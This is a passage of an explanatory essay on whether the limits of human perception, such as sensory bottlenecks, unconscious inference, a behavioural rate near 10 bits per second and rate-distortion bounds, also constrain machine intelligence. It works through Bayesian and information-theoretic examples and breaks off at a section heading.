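# Do the limits of biological perception also limit machine intelligence?

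## What perception leaves out, what it fills in, and three kinds of limit

In perception, an animal or a machine turns signals from its senses into a usable account of its surroundings. Only a small part of what reaches a person's eyes, ears and skin affects what they notice, remember or do. The signals that do get through usually fit more than one state of the world, so the brain guesses between them using past experience. Artificial systems that recognise images and answer questions about them also face ambiguous signals and have limited resources. The source of each limit on human perception determines whether these systems must share it, and whether it would cap what they can know or do.

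### How little gets through

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, such as how a fair coin landed. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities that can be told apart, so twenty yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining candidates can pick one object out of about a million. Unlikely events carry more information than likely ones. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, or 1 bit for the coin and about 2.6 bits for the roll of a fair die. The number of bits doesn't depend on meaning. A picture of television static, for example, holds more bits than a picture of a stop sign.

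A bottleneck is a stage of processing that passes on much less information than it receives. When a driver approaches a junction, a modest digital picture of the street in front of her would take up 24 million bits before compression, with a million pixels and 24 bits for the colour of each. Her choice between braking and driving on conveys at most one bit. Over longer stretches of behaviour, estimates of the rate at which people turn information into action run as low as 10 bits per second. Losing information can help. The colour of the parked cars has no bearing on whether to brake, so the driver is better off without it. A bottleneck becomes a problem when the information it discards turns out to matter.

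Part of the narrowing comes from selective attention, which favours some inputs over others that arrive at the same time. A listener at a noisy party who follows the person opposite can rarely report what people at the next table were discussing, even though both conversations reach the ears together. Short-term memory narrows things further because it holds only a little material for a few seconds. Someone can remember a login code from a phone long enough to type it in, but often forgets it if a colleague asks a question halfway through.

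Other losses happen in the sense organs, and paying closer attention cannot undo them. The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave an example in his 1878 address *The Facts of Perception*. The eye reduces the visible spectrum to three basic sensations, so different mixtures of light, such as red with green-blue and yellow with ultramarine, look the same white. Once the eye has reduced two mixtures to the same three values, nothing later in the visual system can tell them apart. In hearing, by contrast, no two chords made of different tones sound exactly alike.

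### Unconscious inference

Helmholtz concluded that sensations are signs of things, not images of them. A sign need not resemble what it stands for, as long as the same object always produces the same sign under the same conditions, because regularities among the signs then follow regularities in the world. If a berry forms red pigment and sugar together as it ripens, people who eat such berries will experience redness and sweetness together, and will come to expect sweetness when they see red.

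Helmholtz called this step an unconscious inference and described it as a kind of syllogism. The major premise is a general rule drawn from a long series of experiences that the person has individually forgotten, and the minor premise is the fresh impression. The person sees or feels the conclusion with no sense of having reasoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes one of his examples, which involves touch. A person who puts two fingers on a table and feels a grain of sand under each perceives two grains. If she presses the same two fingers together with a single grain between them, the same two nerves may send the same signals, but she perceives one grain because she knows where her fingers are.

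Helmholtz held that people learn such rules, while his rival Ewald Hering held that the ability to see a spatially ordered world is inborn. On either view, something is in place before the signal arrives. It is now called a prior, meaning the assumptions a system has before it processes the current input. A prior can come from learning, from evolution or, in a machine, from its designer.

In *Unconscious Inference*, the vision scientist Patrick Cavanagh (2025) traces the idea to Ibn al-Haytham, more than 800 years before Helmholtz, and explains why vision depends on such inference. A dark patch in an image may be a shadow, a hole, hair or cloth. Some neurons measure local features such as brightness and orientation, and a further stage must find the scene that best accounts for those measurements. It does so within about a tenth to a third of a second, before the viewer becomes aware of anything.

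Anyone can observe this process at the blind spot. There are no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so each eye receives nothing from one patch of its visual field. *Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* (Carbon, 2014) gives a simple demonstration. The viewer draws an X on a sheet of paper and a black disc some way to its right, closes the left eye, and looks at the X with the right eye from about 40 centimetres. As the viewer's head moves slightly, the disc at some point vanishes and plain paper appears in its place. If lines run into the missing region, the viewer sees them continue across it in whatever way best fits the surrounding pattern.

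Predictive processing is a theory of how a brain might do this. An internal model of the scene predicts what the senses should be receiving. The brain repeatedly compares this prediction with the actual input and uses any mismatch, called the prediction error, to correct the model. On this account, the blind spot sends no signal, so no error can arise there and the prediction stands. Cavanagh points out that the theory describes how a brain might test and correct a model of the scene, but not where the first version of that model comes from. A rival school, which began with the psychologist James Gibson, holds that no inference is needed because the light reaching a moving observer contains enough information to specify the scene. Cavanagh answers that this view has difficulty explaining ambiguous pictures, which the same person can see in two ways while the input stays the same.

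Guesses can also override input that is present. The Müller-Lyer figure consists of two lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. On one line the fins fold back along the shaft, as on a double-headed arrow. On the other they spread outwards, and that line looks longer. The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that the spreading fins match the far inside corner of a room, while the arrowheads match the near outside corner of a building. A farther line must be longer to make an image of the same length, so on his account the visual system enlarges the line with the spreading fins.

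This explanation is attractive but may well be wrong. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) reviews several alternatives, including averaging over the length of the whole figure and blurring of fine detail. No complete account is generally accepted. Amir and Firestone also argue that the bias is inborn and very old, not acquired by growing up among right-angled buildings. The figure is therefore good evidence that context alters perceived length, but much weaker evidence that a learned expectation about corners is the cause.

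Nobody disputes that a person can measure the lines, know that they are equal, and still see one as longer. Many philosophers and psychologists have taken this to show that vision works independently of belief. Macpherson objects in *Cognitive Penetration and Predictive Coding* that a case where belief fails to change perception does not show that belief never can.

### A guess in numbers

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how much weight an expectation should have against new evidence. In its simplest form, the odds of one hypothesis against another after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

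A picture of a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom may show a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below, since both can produce the same image. Most people see a bump because light usually comes from above. For the same reason, lunar craters look like domes in photographs where the sunlight comes from the bottom of the frame. In *Unconscious Inferences*, Gigerenzer (2012) calls such inferences "smart bets", and an example with invented numbers shows why they are smart.

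Suppose there are 2,000 such pictures, of which 1,900 show bumps and 100 show dents. The prior odds of a bump are then 19 to 1. Each picture also contains a faint smudge that might be a cast shadow, and the smudge indicates the true direction of the light in three pictures out of four. In one particular picture it indicates light from below. That evidence has a probability of 3/4 if the shape is a dent and 1/4 if it is a bump, so it favours the dent by 3 to 1:

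odds of bump to dent = 19/1 × 1/3 = 19/3

This gives a probability of 19/22, or about 86 per cent, that the shape is a bump. Counting the pictures gives the same result. The smudge indicates light from below in 475 of the 1,900 bump pictures and 75 of the 100 dent pictures, so 475 of these 550 pictures, or 86 per cent, show bumps. The best answer is still "bump", although the only direct evidence about the light favours a dent.

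A viewer who always answers "bump" is right 1,900 times out of 2,000. A viewer who trusts the smudge correctly identifies 1,425 bumps and 75 dents, 1,500 in all. Going by expectation is therefore the better policy, though it ignores the smudge and gets all 100 dents wrong. Inference-driven simplification, as it may be called, replaces detail in the input with a simpler account that the prior makes likely, and it is the right choice here.

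The prior that favors bumps stops being correct when the surroundings change. In a collection where half of the 2,000 pictures show dents, the viewer who always answers "bump" is right 1,000 times, while the one who trusts the smudge is still right 1,500 times. The first viewer's eyes and reasoning are no worse than before. Machine-learning researchers call the new pictures out-of-distribution because they differ from the earlier ones in a way that matters to the task.

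### Networks that learn by predicting

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the total on after a simple transformation, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The pattern of activity across the units is the network's representation of its input. During training, a program measures the error in the network's output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, over a very large number of examples. In training by prediction, the program hides part of the data, such as the next word of a sentence, and the network assigns a probability to each candidate. The hidden part is the right answer. The usual penalty is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to the word that came next, so a probability of 1/8 gives a penalty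 of 3 bits.

*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a progression of designs for processing images. Convolutional networks detect local patterns and combine them layer by layer. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other from the start. Vision-language models (VLMs) process such patches together with words, so they can answer questions about an image in text, such as how many cups are on a table in a photograph.

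By the definition of a prior given above, such systems do guess in Helmholtz's sense, because the correlations a network learns in training are expectations it brings to the next image. Some networks also respond to illusion figures much as people do. Yang and colleagues contrast human vision, which relies on prior knowledge and context, with most networks, which work from raw pixels and learned correlations without such rich priors. Cavanagh sees less of a difference, arguing that any system that receives ambiguous images has to choose between interpretations, and that the visual system is itself a neural net. The definition supports his view, and the remaining difference is in how good the expectations are and how far they hold outside the training data.

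### Ceiling, trade-off or removable fault

A limit found in brains may apply to any finite system, may be a drawback of a design that copes well with new cases, or may be an accident of biology. The blind spot is an accident of biology. Octopuses and their relatives have broadly similar eyes but no blind spot, because their nerve fibres leave from behind the receptors.

A *ceiling* is a level that no system with the given input and resources can exceed. In the original collection of pictures, 1,900 correct answers out of 2,000 is a ceiling when the shading and the smudge are the only evidence. Bayes' rule already makes the best use of that evidence, so neither a brain nor a machine can do better on average. To establish a ceiling, we need either a proof like this one or a demonstration that the cases to be told apart produce identical input, as the two mixtures of white light do. Repeated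 failures by actual systems only suggest a ceiling, because the next design may succeed. A single system that reliably scores higher with the same input and resources refutes the claim that a ceiling exists at that level.

A *trade-off* is a limit under which, with fixed resources, improving one ability reduces another. For example, the viewer who trusts the smudge recovers 75 dents and loses 475 bumps. To show a trade-off, an experimenter has to hold the input, system size and amount of computing constant, vary the design or training, and find that gains on one test keep bringing losses on the other. If some design improves both with the same resources, the earlier losses came from poor designs rather than a trade-off. Extra resources may ease a trade-off without removing it, as a second, independent smudge would here.

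A *removable fault* is an error that better training, better tools or more computing can remove without loss of another ability. Suppose that every picture also shows, in one corner, the lamp that lit the scene. A system that still answers "bump" every time makes 100 errors that it could avoid by using the lamp. Training it to do so corrects all 100 without losing any of the 1,900 correct answers. Showing that a fault is removable therefore requires comparing both the error and the system's other abilities before and after a repair. If the repair lowers another score while resources stay the same, the limit may be a trade-off.

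Every such verdict depends on what counts as the system. A person looking at the Müller-Lyer lines cannot make them look equal, but with a ruler can report their lengths correctly even though they still look different. Confusing the two mixtures of white light is a ceiling for anything that receives only the eye's three values, but an instrument that spreads light into its spectrum can tell them apart. Anyone who claims that machines must inherit a human limit therefore has to specify which inputs, tools and resources are held fixed. Measurements on people can establish how tight a limit is, but because all human brains share much the same design, they cannot establish on their own whether a different design would escape it.

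## Measurements on people: how narrow perception is and why

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) surveys measurements from most of the past century and puts the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. It compares this with roughly 1 billion bits per second at the senses, 100 million times as much, and concludes that nobody has explained the gap.

### From the keyboard back to the eye

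A skilled typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, which is 2 words or about 10 characters a second. Each keystroke looks like a choice among dozens of keys, worth 5 bits or so. But English is so regular that a reader can often guess the next letter, and on average a letter adds only about 1 bit to what the preceding text already gave away. The typist's rate is therefore:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

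Typists rely on this regularity. When they have to copy random letters, they slow down sharply.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low figure. A presenter speaking at the recommended 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits per second by the same count. Blindfolded speedcubing separates looking from moving more cleanly, because the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube first and then solves it from memory. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one requires 65 bits, and the competitor absorbed them at about 12 bits per second. Solving the cube took the other 7.3 seconds, at about 9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister argue that inspection would take a much smaller share of the time if hand speed were the limit.

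The cuber also has to remember the arrangement, so the limit might be memory rather than sight. Memory contests test this by demanding longer retention. One record holder in Speed Cards studied a shuffled deck for 12.74 seconds and recalled its order in a session that starts five minutes after the deck first appears. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, which gives 18 bits per second. Another champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, about 5 bits per second. Both rates are within a factor of about two of the typist's. But all of these contests require some storage, so someone who saw far more for a fraction of a second and then forgot it would score no higher.

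The cones, the light receptors that provide colour vision, can each transmit about 270 bits per second. One eye has 6 million of them, so together they could transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve has about 1 million fibres. A strong stimulus can make each fibre fire an average of 50 electrical pulses, or spikes, per second. Each spike carries about 2 bits, for a total of 100 million bits per second across the nerve. The retina's circuits therefore reduce the data rate at least tenfold before the signal leaves the eye.

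This comparison is between how much information the cones could carry and how much people actually use. It also treats neighbouring cones as independent, although they often receive much the same light. The ratio is 10 million when calculated from the optic nerve instead. Even if overlap between the fibres made nine-tenths of their signals redundant, the ratio would still be a million.

### What the rate counts

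Zheng and Meister define the rate as mutual information:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here H(A) is the entropy of a person's actions in one second, the average number of bits an observer needs to identify the action taken. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the context C, which includes the task and everything the person has done so far. If a typist makes no mistakes, an observer who has the manuscript can predict every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero and the typist's information rate equals H(A).

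Without a task, H(A) has no definite value. An observer who records how someone scratches a toe will find more distinct movements by measuring in microns than in centimetres. A task determines which differences count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), which discusses the bandwidth of brain implants, makes the same distinction: when typing, pressing a different key changes the text, while a harder press, a blink or a stray twitch doesn't. The rate excludes all such variation by definition. It also has no clear meaning for dancing or dreaming, which have no correct outcome.

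The rates in the survey run from about 5 to 50 bits per second:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Following spoken English | 13 |
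| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects, over half a second | 30–50 |

In 1952, the psychologist William Hick asked people to respond to whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains that reaction time rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, so the information rate stayed constant. At 5 bits per second, each doubling of the choices adds a fifth of a second to the reaction time.

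Some of the other entries are less reliable. The figure for reading assumes that a reader extracts the full 1 bit from every letter the eyes pass over, and the figure for speech includes much of the redundancy in language, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge. The Tetris entry looks like a mistake. A T-shaped piece can land in 36 ways, which is about 5.2 bits, so at the three to four pieces a second they quote, the rate would be 16 to 21 bits per second, not 7. Narrower definitions give lower rates. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates the capacity of cognitive control, the processes that select and prioritise information, at 3 to 4 bits per second. A few bits to a few tens of bits per second is therefore a fairer summary than 10. Even at 50 bits per second, the senses would still take in information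 20 million times faster.

### Walking, seeing and learning without noticing

Much of what the brain does involves no deliberate choice. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). But he adds that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

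Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, roughly estimates that describing posture takes 465 bits per second. This assumes 14 major joint groups with 10 possible positions each (3.3 bits), sampled 10 times a second. The calculation treats every joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. In walking, each posture largely follows from the last, much as letters do in English, so the true figure must be well below 465, though not necessarily as low as 10. Recovering from a trip depends on fine variations that a typing test discards as noise. Such corrections also draw on experience. Schulich Medicine & Dentistry's *Study reveals brain's predictive power* describes an experiment in which people's muscles responded more effectively to a disturbance when it matched the odds they had learned.

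The only comparable figure for a whole animal's movement comes from a fly. Zheng and Meister used published recordings of the turning force that a tethered fly produces when its surroundings rotate, and calculated 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in the fly's visual system carries about 100 times as much information about the same motion. The 0.62 figure covers only one dimension of flight, and they found no attempt to measure the whole insect. Sauerbrei's objection therefore narrows what the estimate describes, from the output of the whole brain to deliberate, task-directed behaviour. Even if bodily control added 1,000 bits per second, the senses would still receive about a million times more.

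Zheng and Meister answer another objection, that people seem to see sharp, coloured detail everywhere when they glance at a street, by arguing that this is an illusion. Sharpness and colour fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, and people fail to notice because they can look at any spot they wonder about. Dinner guests who close their eyes can describe surprisingly little of the table. Feats of visual memory also correspond to low information rates. An artist who flew over a city for 45 minutes and then correctly drew 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, would have taken in 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second. One report from 1970 does suggest around 100 bits per second, in a woman who apparently combined two random-dot images seen on different days, but no one has confirmed it.

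These replies work well against claims about memory, but less well against the claim that people briefly see more than they can report, because every test they rely on requires a report.

Years of visual experience might also bypass the limit by shaping the brain without passing through awareness. Zheng and Meister use experiments in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes to estimate how much information this unconscious learning provides. Allowing for head movements, the kittens saw edges at orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of 180. A visual system that adapted perfectly would have gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The same rule applies across the whole visual field, so the brain doesn't need to learn it separately for each location.

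The calculation is sound for simple statistics of this kind, but it is weak evidence about richer regularities, such as how faces differ or how cloth folds. This matters for estimating how much a person can know. At 10 bits per second, a century without sleep would bring in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or under 4 gigabytes. The connections between neurons could store up to about 50 terabytes, so storage is clearly not the limit. But 4 gigabytes is an upper bound on lifetime learning only if people take in nothing substantial without noticing it.

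### Proposed causes, and whether machines share them

Zheng and Meister reject the explanation that perception is narrow because individual neurons are unreliable and the brain must average over many of them to get one clean signal. A fibre in the optic nerve can mark the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second, yet it transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person's behaviour. The brain also has few spare neurons. In the fruit fly, many types of neuron exist as a single pair.

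*Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* presents a related model, in which neurons convey information through their firing rates. A receiver needs time to estimate a rate, so more information takes longer to transmit. That could account for Hick's result, but the model doesn't by itself explain why the brain can't save time by dividing the work among more neurons. Digital circuits rarely make random errors and don't depend on estimating firing rates, so a machine wouldn't share this limit.

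Energy limits how much a brain can compute, but brains use far more of it per operation than physics requires. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that at this minimum a brain running on 20 watts could rewrite 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or 78 billion per neuron. Real neurons are much less efficient, which may be why most of them fire so rarely. Even at those low rates, each one carries about 10 bits per second, so scarce energy can't explain why billions of them together produce no more than that in behaviour. Machines also need energy to compute, but their operators can ease this limit by supplying more power.

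A third proposal is that the later stages of thought handle one thing at a time. When two tasks arrive close together, people start the second one late, a delay known as the psychological refractory period. *Artificial Stupidity* lists this delay as one of three human bottlenecks, alongside the small capacity of visual short-term memory and the attentional blink, in which people who notice one item in a rapid stream miss another that soon follows. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one by one. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between sensory input and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. Behaviour would then carry 10,000 bits per second, still 100,000 times less than the senses take in.

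Serial processing therefore explains part of the gap, but nobody has identified the resource that can serve only one task at a time. A shortage of neurons is an unlikely explanation. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of how macaques make perceptual decisions. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, sorted pictures of 1.2 million bits each into 1,000 categories (10 bits) using 650,000 units, the equivalent of a few square millimetres of cortex. The brain has room for many such circuits side by side, though they might interfere with each other if they share features. Zheng and Meister speculate that the neurons are busy with routing. Making tea, for example, takes about 45 small subtasks, and each one needs a different connection between senses, memory and muscles.

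An operator can run a thousand copies of a network on a thousand separate inputs, so the serial limit in its simplest form does not apply to machines. The copies help less when a single decision depends on all of them, because they must then pass their results to a common stage, which may also have limited capacity.

The last possible explanation is that humans inherited this narrowness from earlier animals. Early nervous systems probably steered animals towards food. An animal is in one place and can make only one movement at a time, so a brain for steering did not need to pursue several paths at once, and human thought may have reused the same machinery. Parts of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, also serve cognition, and memory champions often store a list by imagining a walk past its items. This evidence is indirect. The imagined walk shows that people remember places well,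 but it does not show that navigation forces them to think one thought at a time.

*Evolution of the human brain* argues more broadly that the brain grew out of older structures that constrain its size and how much it can store and process. Software did not evolve from those structures. A robot still has only one body and can take only one route at a time, but it can compare a thousand routes before it moves.

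### Would machines work at kilobits per second?

If the limit lies inside the brain, a faster connection to a computer won't remove it. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he regards fingers as too slow a channel, but Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through an implant. Existing implants can't test this prediction, because the ones they cite are slower than the supposed limit. They let people write 90 characters a minute (1.5 bits per second) or speak up to 62 words a minute (about 5 bits per second by the typist's measure).

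Zheng and Meister predict that machines will reach "cognition at kilobits/s", at least a hundred times the human rate. They expect roads to be rebuilt for such machines once the last human driver retires. They argue that machines will excel at every task people now perform "simply because their computing power doubles every two years".

On some tasks the prediction came true long ago. A computer copies text, as a typist does, at millions of characters a second. In StarCraft tournaments, programs playing against people are limited to a rate of action that people can sustain. But the survey's own evidence refutes the argument from computing power. The human brain has enormous processing capacity and a tiny behavioural output, so more capacity doesn't guarantee a higher rate.

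The task also sets a limit, since a choice between braking and driving on carries at most one bit, however fast the computer is. A kilobit per second is useful only where the surroundings offer that many meaningful choices and the machine chooses well among them. To test the prediction, researchers would have to apply the same measure to machines and people doing the same task and subtract the machines' errors. Human measurements give no reason to think machines are limited to 10 bits per second, but they also don't show how fast a machine can make good decisions.

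### Less prediction at the end of a phrase

Experiments on speech show more closely how the brain copes with limited memory. Zou, Poeppel and Ding recorded the magnetic fields of listeners' brains in three experiments for *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension* (2025; full study published in *Nature Neuroscience*, 2026). They measured how strongly the brain's response to each morpheme, the smallest unit of language that carries meaning, depended on the morpheme's surprisal. Surprisal is the number of bits a morpheme carries given what came before. If the response rises with surprisal, the brain has apparently formed some expectation.

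The dependence was stronger within a constituent, a group of words that works as a unit, than across the boundary between two constituents. In "the old dog chased a cat", for example, "dog" continues a constituent and "chased" begins a new one. The size of the effect varied with how certain the boundary was. Zou and colleagues then confirmed the finding in recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people listened to English stories.

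Nai Ding explains the result by compression. In IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI*, he says that turning the words of a finished unit into a single representation takes resources, so the brain can give the next word lower priority at that moment. ESI (2026), the Frankfurt neuroscience institute where Zou works, describes the result as a compromise between prediction quality and available resources. A separate Technion study suggests that people build a summary as they read (Medical Xpress, *Brain Creates 'Summaries' While Reading, Unlike AI Models that Process Full Texts*, 2025).

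The recordings show a weaker response to surprisal, and compression is inferred from that. Randy Harris, a language scholar at the University of Waterloo, offered IBM a simpler reading, that listeners at the end of a constituent are just more open about what might follow. Surprisal should already reflect some of that openness, since it is higher for words that are hard to predict. But *What's Surprising About Surprisal* notes that surprisal appears to contain information about phrase structure, which makes surprisal and phrase structure hard to separate. A more direct test would keep the sentences the same and give listeners something else to remember. If compression and prediction compete for resources, prediction at constituent boundaries should then weaken further.

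Language models face this pressure in a different form. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) points out that their predictions may draw on long-term and short-term memory far beyond a person's. They can keep every word of a long passage available, so they have less need to summarise a phrase as soon as it ends. This takes a lot of computation, because the standard design relates each word to every other, which makes a million pairs for 1,000 words. If the model instead split the passage into 100 phrases of 10 words, compared words only within each phrase, and then compared the 100 phrase summaries with each other, it would need 20,000 comparisons, a fiftieth as many. But it could no longer directly compare words in different phrases, and it couldn't use any detail missing from a summary when processing later phrases.

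Ding expects that building such a hierarchy into language models would make them much smaller, but this still needs testing. Compressing early is probably worth the lost detail for a listener with a small working memory, but whether it is for a machine depends on how much memory and computing power the machine has. Rate-distortion theory gives the least detail that any system must lose for a given amount of memory.

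## Information theory: limits that hold for any finite observer

Information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, sets limits that depend only on how much information a system receives and how much of it the system can keep. These limits therefore apply to both neurons and transistors, whereas measurements on people describe only the human brain.

### Processing cannot add information about the source

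Suppose a camera turns a scene X into an image Y, and a program turns the image into a description Z without any other access to the scene. The data-processing inequality then holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing provides about another. The description can't contain more information about the scene than the image does, because anyone who has the image could get the description by running the same program. The two mixtures of light that look equally white are an extreme case, because I(X;Y) is already zero when the signal leaves the eye's receptors.

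Software that sharpens a blurred number plate doesn't break this rule, because it adds a prior learned from many other plates about which characters usually produce such a blur. If a B and an 8 would leave identical smudges, the sharp character is still a guess. Processing can make information easier to use, though. Text recognition adds no information to the scan of a page, but it lets a reader search the page for a name.

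The same reasoning limits prediction. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2023), in *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning*, apply it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state that serves as their memory. The network computes this state from past symbols, so the state can't reveal more about the next symbol than the whole past does. Some uncertainty usually remains, and a result called Fano's inequality converts it into a minimum error rate. When there are two options, a predictor with error rate P must satisfy:

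H(P) ≥ remaining uncertainty, where H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

H(P) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a coin that lands heads with probability P. It is 0 for a coin that never lands heads and 1 for a fair coin. Since H(0.11) is about 0.5, a predictor with half a bit of uncertainty left must be wrong at least 11 per cent of the time.

### The least error for a given number of bits

A system that observes 1,000 flips of a fair coin but can store only 500 bits could store half the flips exactly and guess the rest, getting 250 wrong on average. Grouping the flips works better. With one bit for every three flips, for example, the system can record which side came up more often and report that side for all three. Of the eight equally likely triples, two are reproduced perfectly and six have one error, so a quarter of the flips are wrong on average. Storing one flip of each triple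 exactly and guessing the other two would get a third wrong.

Rate-distortion theory gives the limit of all such schemes. The rate is the number of bits stored per flip, and the distortion D is the average error that the user will tolerate. The least rate that achieves this error is:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all ways of producing a copy X̂ with average error at most D

For fair coin flips, the minimum number of stored bits per flip is R(D) = 1 − H(D), where D is the average fraction of flips recovered incorrectly and H is the binary entropy function. Storing 1,000 flips in 500 bits gives a rate of one half, so H(D) must be at least one half, and on average at least about 11 per cent of the flips come back wrong. The flips contain 1,000 bits and the store supplies at most 500, so an average of at least half a bit of uncertainty per flip remains, and Fano's inequality gives the minimum error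 rate for that uncertainty. Shannon also proved that codes for long enough lists can come arbitrarily close to this limit.

| Bits stored for 1,000 flips | Wrong, storing some exactly and guessing the rest | Least possible wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 250 | 37.5% | 21% |
| 500 | 25% | 11% |
| 750 | 12.5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Fair flips are the hardest to store because they contain no regularities. If a biased coin lands heads only 11 per cent of the time, 1,000 flips carry about 500 bits, and a memory only slightly larger than that can hold nearly every list without error. A system whose prior fits the world can therefore store more in the same memory. However, a code designed for the biased coin fails if a fair coin replaces it.

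### Keeping what predicts the target

Counting wrong flips treats every flip as equally important. Most tasks, such as deciding whether to brake, depend on only part of the input. In 2000, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, a method for finding a short record R of an observation X that still predicts a target Y. It minimises:

I(X;R) − β I(R;Y)

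The first term counts the bits the record keeps about the observation, and the second counts the bits it provides about the target. The number β sets the weight given to the second term. A low β produces short, crude records, and a high β produces longer, more informative ones. The solutions for all values of β trace a curve showing the most that any record of a given size can reveal about the target. *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory* treats the method as a special case of rate-distortion theory in which the error is the gap between predictions made from the record and predictions made from the full input.

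Suppose a known task depends on only 10 of the 1,000 flips. A record of those 10 flips is enough for the task. The same record is very poor by the earlier standard, because a system that has to reproduce the whole list from it gets 495 flips wrong on average.

The difference matters once the task changes. If someone later asks about one of the other 990 flips, a system that kept only the 10 can do no better than chance, and by the data-processing inequality no later processing can recover the answer. A system that used its full 500 bits could have stored the 10 flips exactly and spread the other 490 bits over the rest. Its error on the rest would be at least 11.2 per cent, compared with a minimum of 11.0 per cent if it treated all 1,000 flips equally. A system can therefore give priority to a known task with very little loss of accuracy on others, as long as it uses its remaining capacity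 to store information about everything else.

Even so, no 500-bit record can answer every question about the list. If every flip is equally likely to be asked about, the average error can't be lower than 11 per cent, and answering some questions more accurately means answering others less accurately. A system that doesn't know its future tasks has to guess what they will be. In *Interplay of episodic and semantic memory arises from adaptive compression*, Nagy, Orban and Wu criticise rate-distortion theory for its assumptions about regularities in the environment. The theory's formulas require someone to specify in advance how likely each input is and how serious each error would be, and a driver in an unfamiliar country may know neither.

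### When a simplification is the best choice

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued against judging people by the standard of an ideal decision-maker with unlimited time and computing power. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths developed this idea into resource-rationality, the view that researchers should ask how well people use their limited resources. On this view, a simplified inference can be the best available policy even though it produces errors that a larger system would avoid. *Rate–distortion theory and human perception* (Sims, 2016) applies the idea to the senses by treating perception as a channel with limited capacity that keeps the loss from errors low.

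A toy model by Baryshnikov and Onaran (2026), in *Efficiency-Complexity Tradeoff and Constrained Percolation*, shows what a larger budget buys. An agent has to take a long series of steps and has b options at each one. The options take random amounts of time, averaging one minute (with an exponential distribution). If the agent can compare every possible route, the average time per step on the fastest one, μ, satisfies:

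μ − 1 − ln μ = ln b

With one option per step, μ is a minute. With two it falls to about 14 seconds, and with ten to just over 2 seconds. But the number of routes grows much faster. Over ten steps, two options per step give 1,024 routes and ten options give 10 billion. If comparing routes also takes time, an agent that ignores most of its options may well arrive first.

Limited capacity can also lead to harmful simplifications. In a simulation, Quillien found that social stereotypes emerge when an agent has limited capacity and its social environment contains some real group structure. A stereotype may save capacity on average and still be wrong about a particular person.

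Resource-rationality is also easy to misuse as an explanation, because almost any mistake looks sensible if the researcher can assume whatever resource demands would justify it. For instance, when people predict a random series of two symbols, their guesses drift with the most recent symbols. One explanation is that they wrongly expect the odds to change. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* proposes instead that maintaining precise beliefs takes mental resources, so people forget older observations. Both explanations predict the drift, so observing it isn't enough to tell which is right.

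Harder tasks offer a better test because limited capacity should matter more in them. Bates and Jacobs (2021) report that in visual search, models with unlimited capacity often overestimate how well people do as the task gets harder, while models based on rate-distortion theory do not.

### How close people come to the bound

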